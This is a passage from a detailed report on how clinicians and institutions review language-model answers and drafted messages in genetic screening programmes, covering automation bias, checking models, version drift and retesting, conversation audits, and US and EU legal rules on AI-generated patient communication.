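For each point on the checklist, the counsellor would mark the sentence that covers it, since it is easy to tick a box without looking. None of the studies described here tested a checklist for reviewing drafts. Sánchez notes that efforts to reduce doctors' cognitive biases have had inconsistent results, and that missing knowledge causes about as many diagnostic failures as bias does. A list that supplies the missing knowledge may therefore work better than a reminder to be careful. Researchers have started to test reminders, including in *Mitigating Automation Bias in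 Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians.

A second language model can check each draft before the clinician sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on portal drafts at Stanford. In one version, the checking model received the patient's message, the draft and information from the record. In the other, it also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. A physician then labelled the errors in 100 drafts, chosen so that the software had flagged about half of them.

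The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts, but the sample contained too many flagged drafts for this rate to apply to Stanford's drafts in general. With past messages to consult, the checking model identified 64.4% of the error types that the physician found, compared with 57.5% without them. It flagged only 36 drafts, so even if every flag was right, it missed at least 21 of the 57 drafts with errors. It also overreported communication problems, raising them in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician, and underreported clinical reasoning problems, raising them in 36 drafts when the physician found them in 54.

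If the second model caught 64.4% of all erroneous drafts and clinicians corrected every error it flagged, 178 of the 500 erroneous drafts in 10,000 would go unflagged. If clinicians missed two-thirds of those, about 119 errors would get through, compared with 333 without the second model. If they stopped checking unflagged drafts, as the breast screening result suggests some might, all 178 would get through, which is still well below 333. The real benefit would probably be smaller because clinicians will dismiss some correct flags, and the model may miss the same subtle errors that people miss.

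False alarms would make clinicians more likely to dismiss the model's warnings. At its specificity of 92.5%, the model would flag 7.5% of the correct drafts, so clinicians would see about 710 false alarms and 320 real ones. Comparing drafts with past replies has a further weakness in genetics, because if counsellors' earlier letters often left out relatives, a new letter that also omits them would look normal. A checking model for genetic letters should compare them with a written list of required content.

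Limiting the number of drafts per reviewer is sensible, but it won't be enough. None of the studies described here compared different workloads, and Biro's physicians missed most of the errors even though they had only 18 drafts to review. A limit is most useful if it gives reviewers time for a specific task, such as noting the main points of their own answer before opening the draft. Sánchez similarly proposes that clinicians form their own view of a diagnosis before consulting the AI, but does not claim that anyone has proved the value of doing so. This extra step would take time, which a genetics programme with few drafts could spare more easily than a busy primary care clinic.

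### Comparing drafts with clinicians' own messages

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write without a draft. Sánchez cites an estimate that 5.08% of US adults who receive outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. That figure covers diagnoses, not portal messages, but it shows that review by a busy doctor doesn't guarantee accuracy. A tired counsellor writing to Anna without a draft might also forget the relatives.

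The error rate in reviewed drafts should therefore be compared with the rate in messages clinicians would have written themselves. If 5% of drafts contain an error and reviewers miss two-thirds of them, 3.3% of messages go out with an error. Patients would be better off with the drafts if the same clinicians made errors in 6% of their own messages, but worse off if they made errors in 1%.

Biro's study can't show whether physicians do better without drafts, because all 20 worked from them. Some of those who missed the child's ketoacidosis might also have missed it if they had read only the message. The Pakistani trial compared erroneous advice with sound advice but had no group without advice, so it shows that errors do harm but not that physicians would have done better alone.

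Other comparisons suggest that clinicians' own writing also contains errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records. They preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, and in one of these the clinician's version had a significant omission. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and apparently 12 in the clinicians'. In the study by Small and colleagues, physicians judged AI drafts of portal replies to be similar in quality to health professionals' replies. But physicians' ratings are a weak test of accuracy if physicians miss as many errors as those in Biro's study did.

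Breast screening shows that a system can mislead experts in some cases and still improve care overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers. Dratsch's experiment showed that radiologists are prone to automation bias, but in the Swedish trial AI support helped them find more additional cancers than any such bias made them miss. Language models have not shown a similar benefit for open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez also reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference.

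Even at equal error rates, model drafts and clinicians' own messages carry different risks. A counsellor may sometimes forget to mention the implications for relatives, but a fault in the prompt can leave them out of every letter, and each reviewer who misses the omission lets it reach another family. The team can, however, fix a prompt permanently, which they can't do for lapses caused by tiredness.

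A programme could run the missing comparison before it sends any drafts to patients. It would remove the names from 200 past questions and assign each question at random to a counsellor who writes a reply from scratch or to one who edits the model's draft. Two other counsellors would mark the replies without knowing which method produced them. The programme should also record how long each reply took, because counsellors might catch more errors in a slow, careful review than in the time they have in daily practice.

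## Keeping the review valid when the model, prompt or guidelines change

When an expert approves a chatbot's answers, the approval covers one combination of model version, prompt, source documents and settings. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that a language model's output depends on all of these, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. The eight South Carolina experts rated answers from GPT-4-Turbo-Preview with one prompt, three sets of documents and OpenAI's File Search. Changing any of these could change the answers, and the old ratings would not apply to the new answers.

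The hospital makes some of these changes, and the company that supplies the model makes others. Medical advice can also change while the software stays the same, so an answer that was correct when the experts approved it can become wrong.

### The reviewed chatbot can no longer run

Nobody can now run the South Carolina system through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's list of retired products, *Deprecations*, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-Turbo-Preview, about nine months after Coen and colleagues published their article. The Assistants tools the team used in the Playground shut down on 26 August 2026, as OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI to keep using a retired model.

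GPT-4-Turbo-Preview was also an alias, a name that points to a dated version of a model. When OpenAI shut it down, the alias pointed to gpt-4-0125-preview. Coen and colleagues don't say which dated version wrote their answers.

A team could build something similar from the published prompt, since File Search also works with OpenAI's newer tools. But a different model would write the answers, so experts would have to rate them again.

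They might soon have to do so again. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements, but a November 2026 version of its list gives shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. A hospital that moved to GPT-5 on the day its old model closed would have to move again in less than nine months. OpenAI has also changed its recommended successor to GPT-5, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

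OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but may give only about two weeks for a preview model. It advises against using preview models for critical work unless the customer can switch quickly. Users of GPT-4-Turbo-Preview got six months, but a hospital shouldn't rely on getting that long when its reviewers may need weeks to mark 300 answers.

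The hospital should also keep its own copies of everything the experts approved. In the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a developer describes losing the only copy of a help bot's instructions, which a former colleague had typed into OpenAI's website years earlier. The bot's documents survived. Another user recovered lost instructions from old logs. OpenAI's replacement for stored assistants and its Evals testing tools are both due to close on 30 November 2026, so the hospital should also store copies of its test questions and results elsewhere.

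### Identical runs with different results

Answers can vary even when nobody changes the model, prompt or guidelines. The most detailed evidence in genetics comes from an early study of GPT-4 at Mass General Brigham. Laboratories decide whether a variant is harmful partly by searching articles for functional evidence, which comes from experiments that show how the variant affects a protein. In *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*, Aronson, Machini and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do some of this reading. Mass General Brigham lists a later version of the study in *NEJM AI*.

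The researchers wrote one prompt to find out whether an article contained functional evidence about a particular variant, and another to find out what the evidence showed. They refined the prompts on 45 articles and tested them on 72 others that geneticists or genetic counsellors had labelled. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they ran the test 29 times on three versions of GPT-4.

They set the temperature to 0 and, in the later runs, fixed the seed, a number that controls the model's random choices. In those runs, OpenAI's code for identifying the system's configuration never changed. The results still varied:

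| Measure, last 20 runs | Average | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with functional evidence that the model found | 92.2% | 2.0 points |
| "No evidence" answers that were correct | 86.3% | 3.1 points |
| "Harmful" labels that were correct | 74.0% | 5.0 points |
| "Benign" labels that were correct | 76.6% | 8.6 points |

If the runs followed a bell curve, the last figure would fall below 68% or above 85% in about a third of them. A laboratory that ran the test only once could therefore have got a very misleading result. Aronson and colleagues had initially assumed that one run would be enough.

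They also report drift, a change in performance over time, before 22 January 2024. This evidence is weaker because they had run GPT-4 Turbo only twice before that date, and they acknowledge that ordinary variation between runs could explain the differences. They also began fixing the seed at about the time the results became stable.

The models are old and the task was sorting articles, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current chatbot's answers to patients. But a hospital can use the same method by running its test several times, measuring the usual spread, and investigating any change larger than that. Averaging five runs would reduce a standard deviation of 2.0 points to about 0.9.

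A fault in the search tool could also make answers worse. OpenAI's *Impact in retrieval quality on file_search* (2025) warns that a problem on 10 September 2025 may have affected searches of files that customers added over almost 21 hours. OpenAI told customers to remove those files and add them again, and reported a full recovery on 16 September. A hospital that uploaded a corrected page about charges during those hours could have got worse answers about cost, even though the page was right.

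### What a newer model gains and loses

Newer models usually do better on average. In *A comparative evaluation of ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4*, experts rated answers about BRCA1, MLH1 and HFE, a gene linked to hereditary haemochromatosis. Average accuracy rose from 3.38 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 to 4.17 for GPT-4, but the gain varied by question.

A model's average score can rise even when some of its answers get worse. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) tested "GPT-4" in ChatGPT on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. With multiple-choice options, its score rose from 88.0% (168 correct answers) to 93.7% (179). The researchers don't report how many answers changed from right to wrong. If they used the exact form of their statistical test, the reported p-value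 of 0.027 fits only one result, in which 16 answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

The researchers asked each question only once per round, so some of those changes may have been ordinary variation. They also couldn't tell what OpenAI had changed, because the menu showed the same model name both times.

Research outside medicine has measured such losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant search results are. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that predict which answers will get worse and found none that worked everywhere. A hospital therefore can't safely retest only the questions that look risky. Reviewers should compare the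 old and new answers to every question and look first at any that got worse.

A model's name is not enough to identify what the experts reviewed. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found that performance differed between the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) criticises a review of mental health studies for treating "GPT-4" as one system when the name covered several versions.

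A hospital can avoid forced upgrades by running an open-source model on its own computers. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing the version and retesting before any upgrade, because newer models did better on average but varied widely. But the hospital would have to maintain the system itself, and a frozen model's medical knowledge would go out of date.

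### When the medicine or the programme changes

The chatbot told patients with an MLH1 variant that colonoscopies are usually needed every one to two years. If a guideline changed that interval, replacing the source document might not be enough. The model could still repeat the old figure from its original training, and the figure might also remain in the prompt, the scripted text or another document. A knowledge base that contains more than one answer can lead to conflicting advice, as happened with CataractBot on hair washing.

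The answer key for the tests needs updating too, or reviewers will mark the new advice as wrong. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, had to correct its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. Its developers had saved the replies from all 28 models, so they could rescore them without running the models again.

When a guideline changes, some patients will already have read the old advice. The In Our DNA SC program had found 179 people with Lynch syndrome by July 2025, few enough for staff to contact each of them if the recommended screening interval changed.

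A variant's classification can also change as laboratories collect more evidence. Suppose a laboratory no longer considers Anna's BRCA1 variant clearly harmful. She may have told her sister about the original result or started planning surgery, so a genetic counsellor should tell her about the change. The chatbot should stop discussing her result until the counsellor has spoken to her.

The chatbot should look up a patient's result each time instead of relying on the model's memory. In *ChatTogoVar*, researchers asked about the medical significance of a variant linked to Parkinson's disease. Their system searched databases and correctly reported the variant's entry in ClinVar, a public record of how experts have interpreted variants. GPT-4o, without the databases, named the wrong gene and therefore the wrong disease. For Anna, the chatbot should use her laboratory's latest report, since a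 public database may not match it.

Programme details change more often and with less warning. In one version of MUSC's instructions, participants click "Sign In" on Helix's website, but on MUSC's newer page the instruction is to click "Participant Login". Most patients would cope with that. An old phone number is more serious, and the chatbot's colonoscopy answer included one for the hereditary cancer clinic.

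Every source document should have a named owner and a date for its next check. The doctor responsible for Lynch syndrome advice should also watch for new guidelines, because a yearly check could leave an outdated screening interval in place for months.

### What to retest after each change

*From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, an article on AI dietary advice, argues that limited retesting is defensible only when a change is isolated and cannot alter clinical decisions. The table applies that rule to a hybrid genetic screening chatbot.

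| Change | Tests to rerun | Who signs again | Does the system pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | All ordinary and adversarial questions, several times each, with old and new answers side by side | Every subject reviewer and the person who approves the whole prompt | The new version stays off until it passes. If the old one has closed, patients get scripted text and a counsellor. |
| Edited prompt | All development and adversarial questions, plus a new batch of ordinary ones | The reviewer for the subject and the person who approves the whole prompt | No, unless the old prompt caused a serious error |
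| New settings, such as temperature or the number of passages retrieved | The same as for an edited prompt, with extra runs | The developer, a genetic counsellor and the person who approves the whole prompt | No, the old settings stay in use |
| New or replaced source document | All questions on its topic, some on other topics, and the passages retrieved | The reviewer for the topic | Only if the old document is wrong |
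| Revised screening guideline | Every question on the condition, after correcting the answer key | A doctor who treats the condition and a genetic counsellor | Yes, for that topic |
| Reclassified variant | The result text and the answers for people with that variant | The laboratory and a genetic counsellor | Yes, for each affected patient until a counsellor has spoken to them |
| New charge, phone number or web instructions | All questions on programme facts, with a test call or click | The programme manager | Only the outdated text |
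| Unexplained change in test results | All questions, with a check of the model version and retrieved passages | The reviewers for the affected topics | Yes, if any answer contains a serious error |

If a phone number is in scripted text, changing it is an isolated edit that the programme manager can approve in minutes. If the number is in the prompt, changing it means editing the instructions the model uses for every answer, so the team has to do the longer set of tests.

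Reviewing each set of 300 answers takes about 30 hours, so two forced model changes a year would take reviewers about 60 hours. Repeated runs would add to this, but reviewers could mark one run in full and read only the answers in other runs that software identifies as different in substance.

If another language model does the picking, the team should freeze its version as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that updates to essay-grading models changed how severely they marked. One upgrade of Claude Sonnet improved a measure of scoring agreement, and the next lowered it by more. A hospital that updated its chatbot and automatic marker together could not tell which had caused a change in the scores.

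Hospitals often plan to return to the previous version if an update goes wrong, but this can also undo improvements. In the study of search judgements, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the judgements the newer version had got right. A hospital also can't go back to a model its supplier has shut down. Its last resort should be scripted text and a counsellor's phone number, because neither depends on the supplier's model.

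### Watching for changes after launch

Retesting works for changes that the hospital knows about. To find other changes, the hospital can ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with the approved ones.

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) proposes an unusual set of comparisons. Harada asked ChatGPT 5.4 to imagine things such as marshmallow, steel, justice and death as solid blocks and choose the harder of each pair. The model made the same choice every time for all 64 pairs that came up more than once. Changing the wider framing of the prompt reversed three of 36 choices.

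Harada ran the test in one session and doesn't claim that it can detect drift. A model might also rank death below steel every week and still start giving the wrong colonoscopy interval. It would be more useful to test with real screening questions. A programme could run 30 of them five times each week and have a counsellor read any answer that differs in substance from the approved one.

The hospital should also log every patient conversation, with the retrieved passages and the versions of the model, prompt and documents. If a counsellor later finds a wrong answer, staff can use the log to find who else received it. The hospital has to store this log itself because a vendor may withdraw access. For example, conversations stored in OpenAI's old Assistants service are no longer available there.

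Patients can report problems through a button beside each answer, but they will miss errors that sound plausible. The In Our DNA SC programme has a better chance to catch these errors at its free first counselling appointment, where the counsellor could ask what the chatbot told the patient and what she understood, then record any misunderstanding. People who never book an appointment may be the most confused, so staff should phone some of them too.

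### How many conversations to audit

Patients and counsellors leave many errors unreported, so experts have to read randomly chosen conversations to estimate how common errors are. If 2% of conversations contain an error and the experts miss none, reading 149 conversations gives them a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, because the chance of seeing none is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. If they miss two-thirds of errors, as physicians did with drafted portal replies, the chance of seeing one falls to 63%, and they would need to read 448 conversations to get back to 95%.

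In Our DNA SC has about 18 positive results a month, so it would need more than eight months to collect 149 conversations even if every patient used the chatbot. That is almost as long as GPT-5 remained a recommended replacement. Conversations with different models shouldn't go into the same estimate, so the programme might never have enough conversations to judge any one version precisely.

A programme this small should read every conversation. At ten minutes each, that would take three hours a month. A larger programme could read a random sample, plus every conversation in which the chatbot refused to answer or the patient mentioned pregnancy, surgery or severe distress. It should report results for the random sample and the selected conversations separately. As with the test answers, two people should read each conversation independently, and at least one should be someone who did not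 approve the prompt.

### When to withdraw the chatbot

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, with temporary suspension if safety is at risk. A genetic screening programme might use these:

- The same minor error in two conversations triggers an investigation within a week.
- One confirmed serious error stops the model from answering questions on that topic the same day.
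- Serious errors on two topics, or one that has led a patient or relative to miss care, stop all model-written answers.
- A fall in the weekly test beyond its usual spread triggers a full retest, even if no patient has complained.

The programme should act on a single serious error without waiting for a statistical trend. After one error in 149 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and a fault in the prompt or documents may already have affected other patients. Staff should search the log for the same error, phone anyone who received it, and keep the model off until they find the cause.

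Someone must be able to stop the model at any hour. A counsellor who finds on a Friday evening that the chatbot is giving wrong advice about inheritance should be able to switch it to scripted text without waiting for a developer or a committee.

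## What the law counts as review and who is responsible

Approving a prompt, editing a draft and confirming an answer hours later are all expert review, but they can have different legal effects. In California, the kind of review determines whether a hospital has to tell patients that AI generated a message. US device rules and the EU's AI Act focus more on whether the people overseeing the software can judge it. None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review.

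### California's AI notice

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. It took effect in January 2025, and Counsel Stack's copy of the state code section, *California § 1339.75* (2024), lists no later amendment. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

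The law covers only "patient clinical information", which means information about a patient's health status. It excludes appointments, billing and other office matters, so the South Carolina chatbot's misleading answer about the cost of counselling would probably not need a notice in California, although it could lead a patient to put off care.

The one exemption lets the clinic leave out both the notice and the contact instructions if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, lists this exemption and the limit to clinical information among the amendments made while the bill was before the legislature.

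Suppose a Californian clinic used three of the arrangements described earlier.

If a doctor reads a language model's draft comment on a cholesterol test, corrects one sentence and sends it, the exemption applies, and the patient does not have to be told that the model wrote most of the comment. The exemption would still apply if the doctor missed a second error.

A clinic must display the notice throughout the chat if a provider has reviewed only the chatbot's prompt. The exemption covers a communication that a provider has read, and a prompt is not a communication to a patient. Reading a sample of test answers does not exempt the new answers that patients receive later. Fixed text that a doctor has read in full would not need the notice, even if a model drafted it.

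An answer that a provider verifies hours later needs the notice, because no provider has read it when the patient receives it. The clinic would have a weak case for claiming that the later check satisfies the exemption. The law does not state when the review must take place, but the clinic has to make sure that the communication includes the notice, and the patient has already read the communication by the time of the check. CataractBot's merged corrections would also need a notice, because the doctor never sees them. The clinic could send the doctor's own words instead, without a notice.

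### Whose review counts, and whether a glance is enough

The exemption may not cover genetic counsellors, the people best qualified to check a genetic result. The California Legislature defines a health care provider as someone licensed or certified under Division 2 of the state's Business and Professions Code. California licenses genetic counsellors under the Health and Safety Code instead, as Counsel Stack's *California § 124981* (2026) shows. The California Department of Public Health's *California Genetic Counselor Licensure Program* requires this licence of anyone who counsels the state's residents.

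Read literally, the law would let a clinic omit the notice if a family doctor checked a BRCA1 letter, but not if a genetic counsellor did, unless the counsellor also held another licence, such as a nursing licence. The legislature may not have intended this. Until a court or the state clarifies the point, a clinic that relies on counsellors should include the notice.

The law also does not define "reviewed". It does not require the provider to know the subject, compare the draft with the patient's record, or document the check. Courts usually try to give each word in a statute some meaning, so "read and reviewed" should require more than reading. But a doctor who quickly reads a short, simple message and thinks it is correct has probably done enough.

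Opening a draft and sending it immediately is harder to defend. The drafts in the Boston study of messages from cancer patients averaged 169 words, which take about 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the hospital's log recorded that a doctor had such a draft open for five seconds, that would be strong evidence that the doctor had not read it.

Physicians can miss errors even when they review carefully, as Biro's study showed, and the exemption lets clinics omit the warning that might have made the patient check. Clinics can still keep the notice on reviewed messages, and for genetic results they should at least keep the instructions for contacting a person.

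### FDA rules on software for clinicians and for patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance, which the FDA last revised on 29 January 2026, is not binding, but the law behind it is. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

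1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns such as a genetic sequence.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

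A chatbot that advises patients fails the third criterion. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, even if giving the same recommendations to a doctor would not make it one. In an FDA example close to Anna's case, software that looks at a patient's family history, mammograms and BRCA1 status and suggests that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms can qualify for the exclusion. A chatbot that suggested this directly to Anna would not qualify.

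Software that gives recommendations to patients can fail the third criterion even when a clinician oversees its use. In the public meeting transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), someone asked about software in an ultrasound device that patients use under medical oversight. An FDA official replied that the software would fail this criterion if it was intended to give recommendations to the patient.

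However, not everything a chatbot tells a patient is a recommendation. FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software for general patient education, even when it selects information to suit the patient. Software can also display laboratory results with general background information, as long as it is not intended to interpret them. A genetic results chatbot could cross these boundaries from one sentence to the next:

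| What the software writes | Reader | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A harmful BRCA1 variant raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer." | Anna | Not a device | It is general education, chosen to suit her gene. |
| "People with Lynch syndrome usually have a colonoscopy every one to two years." | Josh | Unclear | It is a general fact, but he will probably take it as advice about his own care. |
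| "You should have your next colonoscopy this spring." | Josh | Device | It is a recommendation to a patient. |
| "Consider more frequent mammograms for this patient." | Anna's doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | It supports a clinician's decision. |

The FDA looks at what the software is intended to do, so the South Carolina prompt's ban on medical advice would help the hospital argue that its chatbot only educates patients. But the team also wanted the model to cover screening recommendations, which weakens that argument.

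Whether software counts as a device also depends on where it gets the genetic information. The FDA counts a raw file of a patient's variants as a pattern, so software that recommends treatments from such a file is a device even if only doctors use it. This rule does not make a chatbot a device if it works from the laboratory's finished report.

A hospital may be able to use a chatbot without FDA clearance even if the chatbot counts as a device. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) focuses the agency's oversight on device software that could put patients at risk. But a wrong answer about cancer screening could plausibly put a patient at risk. A hospital that is unsure can ask the agency for a determination before launch.

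### When a clinician reviews the draft

Software that drafts messages for a clinician to check has a better case for exclusion. The FDA's examples include software that gathers care instructions to help a professional prepare a patient's discharge papers. They do not include drafted portal replies, but a draft that a counsellor edits and sends is similar. Genetic counsellors should qualify as professionals because the FDA's definition covers anyone a state licenses to provide health care. A counsellor's review could therefore count for the FDA but not for California's exemption.

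Drafts often contain a single instruction, such as "book a colonoscopy", but the third criterion calls for options. Under the January 2026 revisions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception is for software that advises professionals, so it would not cover a patient chatbot.

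The fourth criterion is more demanding. Among other things, the FDA recommends that the software:

- identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version
- point out missing or unexpected information about the patient
- describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it
- put the information that matters most to the decision first

A draft that appears in an inbox with no sources meets none of these recommendations. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because the doctor cannot see what information it took from the patient's record. At the public meeting, an official confirmed that software using a large language model can meet the fourth criterion if it gives professionals enough to check its recommendations independently.

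The FDA also considers automation bias, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion. The agency means urgency caused by the patient's condition. The guidance has no rule about workload, although a doctor with 40 routine drafts to review before lunch may have just as little time for each one.

### Human oversight in the EU

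The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before it goes on the market. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

A chatbot that told Josh when to have his next colonoscopy would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that gave only general education might not be a medical device. The Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

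Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Article 14 does not require anyone to read every answer. A counsellor who watches conversations and can stop the chatbot could satisfy it, and so might one who reads answers later, if she can also switch the model off. Expert review before launch would not be enough on its own, because the article concerns oversight while the system is in use.

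Hospitals also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer than the American rules to addressing the problem of hurried review. A counsellor who has to approve 50 drafts between appointments could argue that her hospital has not given her the necessary support, though the Act sets no minimum review time.

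These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date applies to a chatbot that is high-risk because it is a medical device, but the device rules already apply to it. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

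### What genetics organisations expect

In 2026, the National Society of Genetic Counselors, the American professional body, adopted a statement that genetic counsellors remain responsible when they use AI tools (NSGC, 2026). Under the statement, they should disclose that they used AI, verify the accuracy of the information, validate clinical interpretations and make sure that decisions about care are appropriate.

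The statement covers AI tools in general and does not mention language models. NSGC's *Position Statements* explains that members can comment on a statement before the board votes on it. The AI statement is not law, but a court might consider it when deciding what a reasonable counsellor would have done.

NSGC expects more disclosure than California law requires, because NSGC makes no exception for text that a counsellor has reviewed. A counsellor who edits an AI-drafted letter to Anna should therefore tell her that AI helped to write it, even where the law doesn't require this.

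The statement also calls on developers to work with genetic counsellors and affected communities, and to validate tools rigorously in diverse populations. But it offers less guidance for chatbots that answer patients directly. No counsellor is using the tool when the patient receives the answer, and the statement does not assign responsibility for that answer to the counsellor who approved the prompt, the hospital or anyone else.

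The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), which represents doctors and laboratory specialists in the field, does not appear to have issued a position on patient-facing language models as of October 2026.

### Who answers for a wrong message

A hospital that follows these rules can still face a claim over a harmful error. A message can include California's notice and still contain an error, such as the statement that a patient's sons cannot inherit her BRCA1 variant. The state can act against a facility, clinic or physician that leaves out the notice, but AB 3030 provides no compensation for wrong advice and does not apply to the developer.

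US patients would usually have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which varies by state. They would need to show that someone owed them reasonable care and failed to provide it, and that this failure harmed them. No court appears to have ruled on an error in a language model's message to a patient, so it is uncertain how judges would divide the blame.

| Who may be responsible | Review before launch | Review before sending |
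|---|---|---|
| The clinician | Approved the prompt or a sample of answers but never saw this one, so a claim would have to show that the approval itself was careless | Read and sent this message, so the patient can challenge that specific decision |
| The health system | Chose to let patients read unchecked answers, which makes it the most obvious target | Usually answers for its employees' negligence, and perhaps for poor drafts or an unreasonable workload |
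| The developer | May answer for a defect in the software or for false claims about it | May face the same claims, but can argue that the clinician should have caught the error |

One organisation can have two of these roles. In South Carolina, OpenAI supplied the model, and the research team wrote the prompt and chose the documents. If a hospital used that chatbot and it gave a wrong answer because the prompt lacked an instruction, OpenAI would have a good argument that the fault was not in its product. The hospital would need its records of the model, prompt and documents to show where the error came from.

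The person harmed may also be someone other than the patient, such as one of the relatives left out of the letter to Anna. American courts have disagreed about what doctors owe to the relatives of patients with inherited conditions, so Anna's sister might have no claim even if the counsellor was careless.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so developers can be liable for a defect even if they were not negligent. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

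### Signing without time to check

Clinicians have good reason to worry about approving drafts. The hospital chooses the software, decides how many messages each doctor must handle and benefits from faster replies. If an error gets through, the record shows the doctor's name beside it, and the doctor may be blamed for missing something most colleagues would also have missed. In California, the hospital has also been able to drop the AI notice because the doctor looked at the message.

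Someone able to judge the message must be accountable for it. Patients usually can't tell whether a colonoscopy interval is right, and the developer knows nothing about the particular patient. A counsellor can compare the draft with the patient's record, ask the patient a question and refuse to send the draft. Without accountability for the message, nobody would have a strong reason to do these things.

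This is a good argument for making a clinician responsible for errors she had a fair chance to catch, but it does not justify blaming her for missing one if the hospital gave her ten seconds and no access to the sources. Hospitals set the conditions for review, so they should be responsible for those conditions.

A hospital could put this division in writing before it introduces drafts. The counsellor would be responsible for checking each message against the patient's result and history, and the hospital for the prompt, the source documents, the choice of model and the number of drafts per shift. The counsellor would also have the right to discard any draft and write her own reply without the hospital counting this against her productivity.

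In Our DNA SC could meet these terms because it has so few positive results to report. A busy primary care clinic might not be able to give its doctors enough time to check every draft. If so, it should use drafts for fewer kinds of message, and it should not tell patients that a doctor has reviewed a message if the doctor only had time to click "send".
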